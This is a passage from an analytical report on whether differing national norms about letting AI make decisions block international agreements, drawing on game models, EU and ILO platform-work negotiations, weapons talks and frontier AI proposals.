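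Councils have responded by sharing experience with other councils, drawing up checklists and agreeing to pilot projects before a final decision. *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, published by the German unions' research foundation, the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, suggests that councils distinguish between technology that assists people and technology to which people delegate. This would help a council with little time to concentrate on a system that flags employees for dismissal rather than one that forecasts Saturday's customers. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, Klengel (2026), who directs the foundation's labour law institute, thinks that councils are doing their best but will need standards that apply beyond the single company.

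### Delay and cost

Employers complain mainly about speed. Brenscheidt (2026), in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a guide for heads of personnel, argues that AI changes faster than codetermination can keep up with. One deployment can require parallel talks on data protection, performance management and training. Unless the agreement specifies which changes matter, both sides could have to renegotiate every time a model is retrained. If several departments negotiate separately, the works council can hold the whole company to the strictest terms that any of them accepted.

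These complaints are plausible, and the studies don't refute them. Researchers have compared which firms have a technology, but not how long firms took to start using it after deciding to buy it. They also can't observe the tools that firms never proposed because they expected the council to say no. Such tools probably exist, since many European managers without management software named staff resistance as a reason.

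There is better evidence on the larger claim that councils make firms fall behind, and any delay they cause doesn't seem to add up to a large loss. German plants with councils had faster productivity growth after installing robots, and monitoring software is at least as common in European workplaces with worker representation as in those without it. About three quarters of the managers in the Weizenbaum survey, all of whom deal with a council, see productivity gains from AI. The German deficit in digital equipment from 2016 supports the claim, but it is small and concerns older technology.

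Brenscheidt's guide for employers also acknowledges that councils depend on what the employer chooses to disclose, and that even employers may not know how a vendor's product reaches its results. It recommends involving the council before the company chooses a tool, and reports that negotiations are shorter when companies explain the technology early. It describes promising human review of every decision as unworkable, and advises employers to list the decisions that do need it, such as rejecting a job applicant or dismissing an employee.

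One suggested clause would require managers to explain in writing why they accepted the software's performance rating unchanged. This would do more to prevent rubber-stamping than many laws do. Busy managers normally accept the rating because only overruling it takes effort, and the clause would make accepting it take effort too.

For retrained models, the guide separates material changes, which reopen negotiations, from minor updates, which only require notice. The retailer would then not have to bargain every time its rota program is retrained on another month of sales. This makes the definition of a minor update one of the most important parts of the agreement. If head office can classify updates itself, it could increase the weight the program gives to speed at the till, label the change minor and simply notify the council by email.

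## Arguments about whether different norms block agreement

When the retailer and its works council in Cologne can't agree on the rota program, a conciliation board decides, and a court can enforce the decision. Two governments that disagree about limits on AI autonomy have no such board, and either can refuse to sign an agreement or sign it and then ignore it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* names two additional obstacles to international rules: competition between states, and differences in their ideology, economic system and style of government. Different norms about delegating decisions to AI fall into the second group, but that alone doesn't show that they would block an agreement.

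### How divergence could get in the way

The simplest argument is that people in different countries want different rules. A third of Poles approve of automatic dismissal, compared with 2% of Danes, so any common rule will be stricter than many Poles want or looser than nearly all Danes want. Yet Article 22 of the GDPR already binds both countries. The EU can impose common rules partly because its members can outvote one another on many laws and its court can fine governments that are slow to comply, whereas no one can outvote the United States or China.

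Firms in permissive countries may also gain an edge. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct that it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then adapt their products or engage in regulatory arbitrage, arranging their business so that the rule no longer applies to them. Finally, the government either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules beyond its borders. One possible outcome is no regulation. United Nations University warns of a race to the bottom if countries don't coordinate.

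This pressure is stronger on businesses that can move to another country, such as call centres and companies that train AI models. A shop in Cologne doesn't compete for customers with a shop in Ohio, so a German limit on rota software costs German retailers little.

Governments may also agree to the same words but mean different things by them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every regime relies, from the EU's rules to the Indian court judgment on the Aadhaar identity system. But oversight can mean that a person approves each decision ("in the loop"), watches and steps in when something looks wrong ("on the loop"), or sets objectives and reviews overall results ("over the loop"). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to separate traditions. In aviation the person prevents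 accidents, in debates on autonomous weapons the person authorizes an attack, and in machine learning the person's corrections help to train the model.

Even within EU law, the meaning of "human in the loop" is unclear. A manager who signs whatever the software proposes is in the loop, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that this is not the effective oversight the AI Act demands. *Humanwashing* (2026) adds that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, companies have an incentive to claim that a human does. A treaty with the same exemption would give governments the same incentive.

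AI agents widen the gap because nobody can approve every action of an agent that works alone for days. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) cites concerns that a duty of human oversight may be fundamentally incompatible with such systems. Two governments that signed the same oversight requirement would disagree about whether it banned these agents if one understood oversight as approval of each step and the other as a monthly review.

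Domestic groups can also block a deal that both governments want. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described negotiators as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the domestic groups that must accept the result. He used the term "win-set" for all the deals that a country's domestic groups would accept. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. The American win-set is small because 34 of 100 senators can block a treaty. Groups can also reject a deal without a vote, as when a debtor country's unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated.

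The polls may therefore be a poor guide to what governments can sign. Clear majorities in every country in the Melbourne survey expect international laws on AI. But Putnam expects the people with the most at stake to have special influence, and a company that sells AI agents has far more at stake in a limit than any one cashier. He also distinguished governments that cheat from those that can't deliver what they promised, which he called involuntary defection. Outsiders struggle to tell the two apart, as when most EU governments missed the December deadline for the directive on platform work.

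### Agreeing on the rule but not the reason

Different norms don't make a deal impossible, because people who disagree about principles often agree on what to do. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argued that law depends on agreements of this kind. Judges who can't agree on a principle still decide the case, using the narrowest explanation that will do. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) describes a second form, in which people agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" but disagree about what it requires.

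Governments currently agree on the phrase "human oversight" but not on a specific practice. An agreement on practice would have to be much more detailed, for instance that nobody loses a job until a person has read the file and can reverse the decision. They could support such a rule for different reasons, without having to persuade one another. France might support it because its law already gives employees a hearing, Japan because its courts want reasons that a program can't supply, and an American state because it sees the rule as protection against discrimination.

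Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wrote about a split between experts, not states: some worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others about much more powerful future systems. They argued that the two camps could back the same policy for different reasons when the underlying dispute is intractable and the practical problem is urgent. They also warned that such an agreement can break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out its limits, and can cut short a debate that might have produced a better policy. If it is sloppily drafted, it settles on a phrase like "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything.

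Stix and Maas don't extend this argument to governments. Two groups of experts who issue a joint proposal have little to gain by secretly breaking it, but governments may have a great deal to gain by secretly breaking an agreement. Scientists have found reaching agreement feasible. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* reports that leading American and Chinese scientists agree on red lines that include autonomous replication, meaning AI systems that copy themselves without human help.

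Another objection, a philosophical one, is that norms everybody can accept for their own reasons will have too little content to mean much. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues attribute this objection to Wong and reply that a norm is stronger when several traditions support it. Their example is human rights, which Buddhist and Western thinkers defend from very different views of the human person. This is a fair answer for rules with definite content, but not for vague ones.

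Countries could also get around the disagreement by accepting a low common minimum and remaining free to go further, so Germany could keep its works councils and Sweden its duty to negotiate. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues similarly argue that the world needs common rules in only some areas and that different rules may be better in others, such as health care. However, a low minimum requires almost no change from strict countries, which already exceed it, so the adjustment falls on the permissive countries, whose consent is hardest to get. If negotiators lower the minimum until those countries don't mind it, it may no longer change what anyone does.

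Disagreement within a country can even help it reach agreement with others. Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn summit, where Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States to free its oil prices. Chancellor Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but could hardly have got it past his own finance ministry and the bankers, so he "let himself be pushed" by foreigners. Putnam also gives a numerical example, which can be applied to AI. Suppose 45% of a country's legislators want a joint limit on dismissal by software and would rather have no treaty than a limit on AI agents. Another 45% have the reverse preferences, and 10% would take either treaty over none. Each treaty would then pass with 55%, so the negotiators can accept whichever one the other country prefers. If 90% wanted only the dismissal limit, a partner who insisted on limiting agents would get no treaty.

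### Misunderstanding or real conflict

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think people exaggerate how much values clash. *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, by Gabbott, also observes that commentary on AI governance tends to assume an East–West conflict. Some of the evidence cited for this conflict is wrong. Western writers often described China's social credit system as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens, but it was a patchwork of separate platforms. Widely reported American figures for Chinese public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. People in China often treated the United States as representative of the whole West and overlooked Europe's quite different privacy law. Labour law is just as easy to misjudge, since China gives workers replaced by AI more protection than Ohio does.

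These cases show that misunderstandings are common, but they don't show that misunderstandings, rather than interests, stop governments from agreeing, which is much harder to establish. The paper drew on a 2019 workshop of academics, who have less to lose from cooperation than defence ministries do. It accepts that deep disagreements will remain, for example about the individual and the state. Even two governments that understand each other perfectly may want incompatible things.

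### A game with two countries

A small game with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. Two countries each decide whether to limit what AI may do without human approval. A country without a limit gains *b* from delegation. It also takes *c* = 2 from the other country if that one has a limit, because business moves to the country without a limit. And it creates a risk that lowers each country's result by *r* = 3. The first country is cautious, with *b* = 2, and the second is more eager to delegate, with *b* = 5. Each cell gives the first country's result and then the second's.

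| | Second country has a limit | Second country has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| **First country has a limit** | 0, 0 | −5, 4 |
| **First country has no limit** | 1, −5 | −4, −1 |

Both countries prefer a joint limit (a payoff of 0 each) to no limits (−4 for the first country and −1 for the second), although the second values delegation more than twice as much. Their different norms therefore don't prevent a deal. The problem is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by dropping its limit whatever the other does. A country that drops its limit while the other keeps its own gets 1 if it is the first country and 4 if it is the second.

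If the second country's *b* rises to 7, it gets 7 − 6 = 1 without limits, so it no longer wants the deal. The first country still gains 4 from a joint limit, so it could secure agreement with a payment of more than 1 and at most 4, in money or perhaps in access to its markets. Once the second country's *b* reaches 10, it would want more than 4, which is more than the first would offer. Divergence therefore blocks agreement only past a threshold in *b*, which is 6 without payments and 10 with them.

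Enforcement is a problem on both sides of the threshold. Two cautious countries with identical norms, both at *b* = 2, would each still gain 1 by cheating. The usual remedy is repetition. Suppose that the countries play every year, that one breach ends the agreement for good, and that each year counts only δ times as much as the year before. A cheat gains *b* − 1 once and then loses 6 − *b* every year afterwards, so keeping the agreement pays if

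δ ≥ (*b* − 1)/5

The cautious country needs a δ of at least 0.2, which almost any government would have, while the keener one needs at least 0.8. Differences in norms therefore make a deal harder to keep well before they make one impossible to reach.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly every international agreement requires governments first to bargain over which deal to adopt and then to enforce it. Choosing a payment between 1 and 4 is a bargaining problem of this kind, because both countries would prefer any figure in that range to no deal but would disagree about which. He also found that when governments care a lot about the future, agreements are easier to enforce because the threat of retaliation works better, but harder to reach because it is worth holding out longer for good terms that will last.

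In the game, clearing up a misunderstanding could make agreement possible. Suppose the second country, with *b* = 5, wrongly believes that *r* is 1. It then expects 5 − 2 = 3 from having no limits and refuses the deal. Better evidence about the risk would change its mind, but would not sway a country that already knows the risk and values delegation at 7.

A large enough risk makes the agreement self-enforcing. If *r* were 8, the second country would lose 1 by breaking the limit alone (5 + 2 − 8), and the first would lose 4. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a fuller model of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider losing control bad enough, pausing is best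 for each whatever the other does. If they consider it somewhat less bad, each will pause only if it trusts the other to. If they consider it less bad still, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

That model depends on how a state perceives the cost, and two states may perceive it differently. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. The polls are limited evidence, since public worry doesn't determine how a government weighs the danger against its rivalry with another power.

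### Harm at home and harm across borders

In the game so far, the risk reaches both countries. That fits an advanced system that might escape human control, but not a program that dismisses a cashier in Ohio, which harms no one in Cologne. The next table compares the two situations, with *b* still at 2 and 5. In the right-hand column, each country suffers only from its own lack of a limit.

| | Risk crosses the border | Harm stays at home |
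|---|---|---|
| Results with no limits | −4, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Results with a joint limit | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Most that the first country would pay for a joint limit | 4 | 1 |
| What the second country would want for agreeing | nothing | more than 2 |

When the harm stays within the country that allows it, the same difference in norms that did not block a deal before now does, but the countries also have less need of a deal. If no business moves (*c* = 0), the cautious country can adopt its own limit and get 0 instead of −1, while the keener country goes without one. If *c* = 2, adopting its own limit would leave the cautious country at −2, so it gives up the limit. Limits on decisions about workers are therefore mostly a matter for national law, except in industries where the jobs can move abroad. Even in those industries, a government can apply its rules to every firm that employs people on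 its territory, as Germany does with the American retailer.

In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) assessed whether states have reason to cooperate in nine policy areas, considering cross-border harm, regulatory arbitrage, unequal capacity to regulate, and the need for systems to work together. They found a strong case for cooperating on model evaluation and incident monitoring, and a weaker or mixed one for data privacy and bias, the two areas closest to workplace rules. A retailer operating in several countries might disagree somewhat, because a single set of rules would let it run the same program everywhere.

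For advanced AI systems, by contrast, every country has a stake in what the others allow, so the gains from a joint limit are larger and management culture probably matters less. A government's potential gains from a powerful autonomous system depend much more on military strength and economic growth than on whether its managers prefer to schedule staff themselves. A country could let employers hand dismissal decisions to software and still want a ban on systems that replicate themselves.

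Cheating also becomes a greater threat the longer a pause lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, an agreement can hold as long as each country's gain from it at least covers the monitoring needed to make cheating unattractive. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so each month a cheat could catch up faster and leave the other side less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause.

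Gan's dates depend on assumed inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe without any pause, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact months. Gan estimates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Roussel and colleagues also find that a race is hardest to avoid when rivals are nearly equal. By this reasoning, two rivals with the same delegation norms and the same number of chips would find it harder to keep an agreement than two with different norms and unequal numbers of chips.

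Domestic and cross-border harm are not entirely separate. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues single out systems built in one region and used in another as a case for international agreement, and the software that screens job applicants in Cologne may well come from California. The two sorts of limit also differ in how easily anyone could check them. Under the five-year plan, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, but they could not count how many managers read the file before signing.

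## The record of international negotiations

If delegation norms blocked agreement, the governments holding out in negotiations should be those whose employers and voters are most willing to let software decide. If money or security matters more, the holdouts should be countries with large platforms, AI companies or armies. Real negotiations are hard to match to either prediction because a law or treaty usually covers several issues, and a government can reject it over a clause that has little to do with AI.

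### Two defeats for the Platform Work Directive

The European Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021. It restricted what a platform's software could decide about couriers and drivers, and it presumed many of them to be employees unless the platform proved otherwise. On 13 December 2023, after six rounds of talks, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text. That text presumed that anyone who met two of five criteria was an employee, according to Manila Bulletin's *French-led resistance blocks EU deal on app workers* (2023).

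Nine days later, twelve governments rejected the deal. The IOE, the international employers' organization, lists them as Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden. They thought Spain, which was chairing the talks for the member states, had moved too far from the governments' common position. Henning wrote on the German news site netzpolitik.org that Sweden would have preferred no regulation and France wanted fewer rules.

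The list of twelve governments that refused the deal does not match national attitudes toward delegating decisions to AI. Sweden and Finland both refused it, although Swedes and Finns are among the Europeans least willing to accept dismissal by an automated system. Poland, where approval of such dismissals is highest, was not on the list. Sweden's strong worker rights may explain its resistance. Swedish governments leave pay and conditions largely to unions and employers, so an EU definition of who counts as an employee would intrude on collective agreements.

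Commercial interest predicts the list only a little better. Estonia is home to the ride-hailing company Bolt and Finland to the delivery company Wolt, but Spain, which pushed hardest for the law, is home to the delivery company Glovo.

Belgium then took over the Council presidency and reached a weaker deal with the Parliament on 8 February 2024. It also failed, with France, Germany, Estonia and Greece still withholding support. Euronews' *EU deal on platform workers falls apart again* (2024) identifies the presumption of employment as the divisive point from the start.

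Under the EU's voting rules, France, Germany, Estonia and Greece were just enough to block the law. A law of this kind needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the population, and a blocking minority must include at least four governments. France and Germany together have about 34% of the EU's population, and Estonia and Greece brought the total to almost 37%. Estonia and Greece both changed sides when ministers met on 11 March, though either switch alone would have ended the blocking minority.

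Agence Europe's *Member States' employment and social affairs ministers finally agree on Platform Work* reports that Germany's labour minister, Hubertus Heil, had to abstain because the Liberals, a junior partner in his coalition, would not support the text. Germany is the country best known for codetermination, yet it withheld its vote on a workers' rights law. This is a simple case of Putnam's domestic game, and Germany's position had little to do with German views on software.

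France objected to the substance. Its representative wanted the presumption to apply only where a platform really controlled and directed the worker, and only national governments to define those terms. President Macron's political opponents in the European Parliament accused him of protecting Uber. By the final vote in October 2024, France was in favour and only Germany abstained, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts directive on digital platform workers* (2024).

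The concessions that won over the holdouts are the best evidence of what they had been resisting. The final deal dropped the five criteria and lets each country decide which facts show that a platform controls a worker. Luxembourg worried that platforms would shop around for the most favourable law. Spain complained of an "á la carte" presumption in a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2024), but said the chapter on algorithmic management had kept the wording agreed in December 2023. Spain was criticizing the deal, so it had no reason to exaggerate what had survived. Austria's statement in the same minutes concerned only its own intermediate category between employee and self-employed.

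Governments that disagree a good deal about software at work accepted a ban on letting it close a courier's account, and spent more than a year's worth of political effort on who counts as an employee. This is good evidence that different delegation norms don't make common limits impossible, though it would be stronger if the ban had covered all workers. Platforms stood to lose far more money from a presumption of employment than from having a person review suspensions, and employers outside the platform economy had little reason to fight a rule that didn't apply to them.

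### A world treaty on gig work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) took up the same subject globally. In June 2025, a majority of governments and the workers' delegates decided to write binding standards, against the wishes of employers and of governments including Switzerland, India and the United States (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The employers then concentrated on keeping the text general. The World Employment Confederation (2025), a trade body for private employment agencies, welcomed a convention based on principles because countries could adapt it more easily, and noted that the wording on algorithms resembled the EU directive's. Delegates had covered only about 15% of the text by the end of that year's session.

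The negotiations ended on 12 June 2026, when the conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. These totals count delegates rather than countries, because each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who vote separately. A convention needs two thirds of the votes cast. The table lists some governments' votes, as reported in Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026), beside what is known about the delegation of decisions in each country.

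| Government | Vote | Attitude, practice or law at home |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Most management software of the six countries the OECD surveyed, and few limits on dismissal |
| Britain | Abstained | A 2025 law made fully automated decisions easier |
| India | Abstained | A public that trusts AI but also reports fear of it in jobs such as manager |
| Japan | For | Least management software of the six, and strict courts on dismissal |
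| China | For | A public that trusts AI, and a legal right to refuse some automated decisions |
| France and Germany | For | Management software in about four firms in five, with legal limits on its use |

Public attitudes don't explain these votes, since China and India both have trusting publics and voted differently. Domestic law explains them somewhat better. Governments whose laws already restrict automated decisions or dismissals had little to lose from the convention, while the American and British governments would have had to tighten their laws or explain why they hadn't. Six cases are too few to prove this, and a vote at the conference commits a government to little. China, for example, voted for a text that obliges members to respect freedom of association, although China allows no independent trade unions.

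The American delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, said that Washington did not support a prescriptive binding convention in a fast-changing part of the economy, and that "overly rigid rules hinder innovation". The United States rarely accepts ILO conventions on any subject, having ratified 14 of more than 190, so its position may not reflect a norm that permits delegating organizational decisions to AI.

New Zealand also voted against. Its workplace relations minister, Brooke van Velden, watched the negotiations and met DoorDash, DiDi and Uber at the conference. MBIE's *Report on Overseas Travel* (2026), a cabinet paper released by the employment ministry, shows that she used the trip to promote New Zealand's new test for who counts as a contractor and to argue for "flexible, targeted regulation". What she learned about the committee's work informed her vote. Here too the stated concern was contractors'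 status, and the paper contains no objection to human review of automated decisions.

### What the convention requires of software

The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) has looser rules on software than the EU. It obliges governments to make platforms tell workers, before they start, whether automated systems monitor them or generate decisions about their work. Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work. They can also request a review, "as appropriate", if a platform withholds money, suspends or closes their account, or ends their engagement. The platform must have "appropriate human involvement" in these processes.

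The EU directive limits the decisions that software may make alone. For example, a program may not close a courier's account, because a person must make that decision. The ILO convention sets no such limit. It allows the program to close the account and lets the courier ask for a review afterwards.

The strength of the remedy depends on the phrase "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that it must mean a person who can examine the facts, listen to the worker and reverse the decision, so running the same program again would not count. That is the sensible reading, but De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and a reluctant government could satisfy the wording with much less.

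The negotiating record won't settle the matter, because employers' and workers' spokespersons drafted the articles on responsible use, review and account closures in private, leaving less discussion on record than for other articles. Governments received a finished compromise, and the EU told the conference that it deeply regretted the procedure (European Union, *ILC114*, 2026). The vagueness therefore can't be attributed to a clash between governments with different norms. Employers and unions, who disagree about software in every country, agreed on a phrase that each could accept.

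A ratifying country can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting both sides, and must protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. The convention binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the first two do so, so it can't be in force before mid-2027. Delegates ran out of time to finish the non-binding recommendation meant to give detailed guidance, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

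Like the EU directive, the convention covers people who work through platforms, so it would not help a cashier. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* raises the question of whether human review should extend to other workers, since many ordinary firms now use management software.

### Agreements that ask for little

Agreements on AI in general have attracted more signatures, usually because they require less of their signatories. The most demanding is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU, and non-members can also join the treaty. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories,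 including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

During drafting, the United States and some other governments wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies. The compromise makes the treaty's principles binding on public authorities, such as a city council that uses AI in hiring, and on companies acting for them. For other companies, each government chooses between applying the same obligations and addressing the risks through "other appropriate measures". The treaty excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

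The treaty requires safeguards for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects, but it doesn't specify which decisions a human must make. The American position on private companies fits both explanations, because the United States gives employers wide discretion over software and is home to most of the companies that sell it.

The AI summits asked even less of governments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including China, India, Japan and the EU, backed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a promising industry, whereas the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

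The statement set no limit on what AI may decide, so neither refusal can have been meant to protect a right to delegate decisions to AI. A year later, in Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed an explicitly voluntary declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The American delegation also rejected global governance of AI at that summit, which did not conflict much with endorsing a voluntary declaration.

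In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military uses. The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Roberto Viola, speaking there for the EU, called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). The dialogue can't bind anyone. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026, calling it an overreach by the UN. Only Paraguay joined the United States, while 117 countries voted in favour.

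The American record is difficult to interpret because the United States has permissive employment law, the leading AI companies and the largest military budget. Comparing it with other countries can't separate these causes, but comparing it over time helps a little. The American government signed the Council of Europe's treaty in September 2024 and refused to sign the much weaker Paris statement five months later. The president changed in that time, but employment law, company interests and American attitudes to machines barely did.

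### Twelve years of talks about weapons

The longest-running government discussions about human control over machines concern weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, has been the main forum since 2014. The talks cover systems that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2019, the parties agreed that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine. Few dispute this principle, but it doesn't settle whether a commander who launches a drone has decided to attack the targets it selects hours later.

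Governments' disagreements about human control of weapons have often been over wording, like the disputes over "human in the loop". Many governments want "meaningful human control". Since 2012, American policy has called for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, which people can exercise when they design or launch a weapon. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly, as systems that nobody could switch off once they had started, that the ban would have covered few real projects.

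Governments gave an expert group until 2026 to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 November to consider the result. Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* whether it would be another missed opportunity. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. By the middle of the week, the campaigners' coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW has about 130 parties.

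The conference ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November without starting treaty negotiations. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. States will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open. The instrument might still become a binding protocol, but any party can slow it down at a later meeting. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, objected that armies are already using such technology while diplomats delay.

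Russia has argued for years that the existing law of war is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. It is also fighting a war in which both sides use more and more automated drones, which is a simpler explanation for its position than any Russian belief about machines. The American position changed faster than a national norm could. In December 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 166 votes to 3. A year later it voted with Russia against the next one.

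Because the CCW works by consensus, a handful of governments could stop 98 from opening negotiations. At the ILO, the opponents and abstainers together had 44 votes out of 450 and could not block the majority. But the ILO's majority can't bind the United States to a convention it won't ratify, and a majority of CCW parties couldn't have bound Russia either. Outside the EU, a majority vote produces a treaty that binds only the countries that join it. Such a treaty is very useful for couriers, because each country can protect those on its own streets. It is less useful for weapons, because the countries that stay out are the ones whose weapons worry the others.

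Much else about weapons doesn't apply to companies. In arms talks, governments negotiate limits on themselves, and each can veto the result. When governments regulate employers, the employers can lobby but have no vote in parliament, although they do vote in the International Labour Organization. An army can't easily check whether a rival's drone waits for a human order, because a software update could change that overnight. A court, by contrast, can order a retailer to hand over its records.

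Personnel decisions are also less urgent than military ones. Navies have guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor might not react in time, but a shop has time to review a cashier's dismissal. A company can reinstate someone it dismissed by mistake. Human approval is therefore easier to require in a company than in a war, and the failure in Geneva is weak evidence about the prospects for workplace rules.

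### Limits on the most advanced systems

The clearest agreement between the United States and China on how much authority to give machines came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials from the two countries had held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva that May. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, presumably those on advanced chips.

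Two governments with very different political systems could make this statement because neither wanted software to launch its missiles and each feared a mistake by the other. In the two-country game, this is the case where the risk is so large that each side keeps the limit whatever the other does. The statement does not provide for inspections, and it covers the decision to launch but not the warning systems that would inform it. A president with six minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would have formal authority over the launch but perhaps little practical control.

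Talks about advanced AI in general have gone less well, and the disputes have been about competition. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials, at talks in July, had defended distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) as a standard technique. The US government sees Chinese companies' use of it as a way of copying American models. Neither position depends on how much authority Chinese or American managers give to software.

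Companies have meanwhile proposed limits of their own. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *n* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

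(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

and a lower figure is better. A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would score (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push developers towards reinforcement learning. This last objection is strong, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing long tasks without making it better at predicting the next word. A developer at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable that way.

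A limit on ability is also different from a limit on autonomy. A model below the agreed perplexity limit could handle a company's dismissals without human oversight, while one above it might only answer questions. The two companies disagree about measurement, and both are American, so their dispute can't show how national norms would affect such a deal. A broader agreement would also need Chinese developers, and governments willing to let competitors agree to hold back, which antitrust law normally discourages.

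The table sets out each case as it stood in early December 2026.

| Case | What it would limit | Who resisted, and their stated grounds | Likely source of the resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Software's power to suspend or dismiss platform workers | Twelve governments in 2023, then France, Germany, Estonia and Greece; mainly the presumption of employment | Labour law, coalition politics and some commercial interest | Adopted in October 2024 with the rules on algorithms intact |
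| ILO platform work convention | Automated decisions without explanation or review | United States and New Zealand; rules too rigid | General dislike of binding labour rules, and commercial interest | Adopted 406 to 8 in June 2026, in force a year after two ratifications |
| Council of Europe AI convention | AI that endangers human rights | United States and others; private companies should be exempt | Commercial interest and permissive law, hard to separate | Signed by the United States, Britain and the EU, with a choice of rules for companies |
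| Paris statement | Nothing specific | United States, too much regulation; Britain, too little clarity | Government policy | About 60 signatories |
| Delhi declaration | Nothing specific | No major power | None needed | More than 80 endorsements, all voluntary |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing specific | United States; beyond the UN's role | Government policy and strategic interest | First dialogue held in July 2026 |
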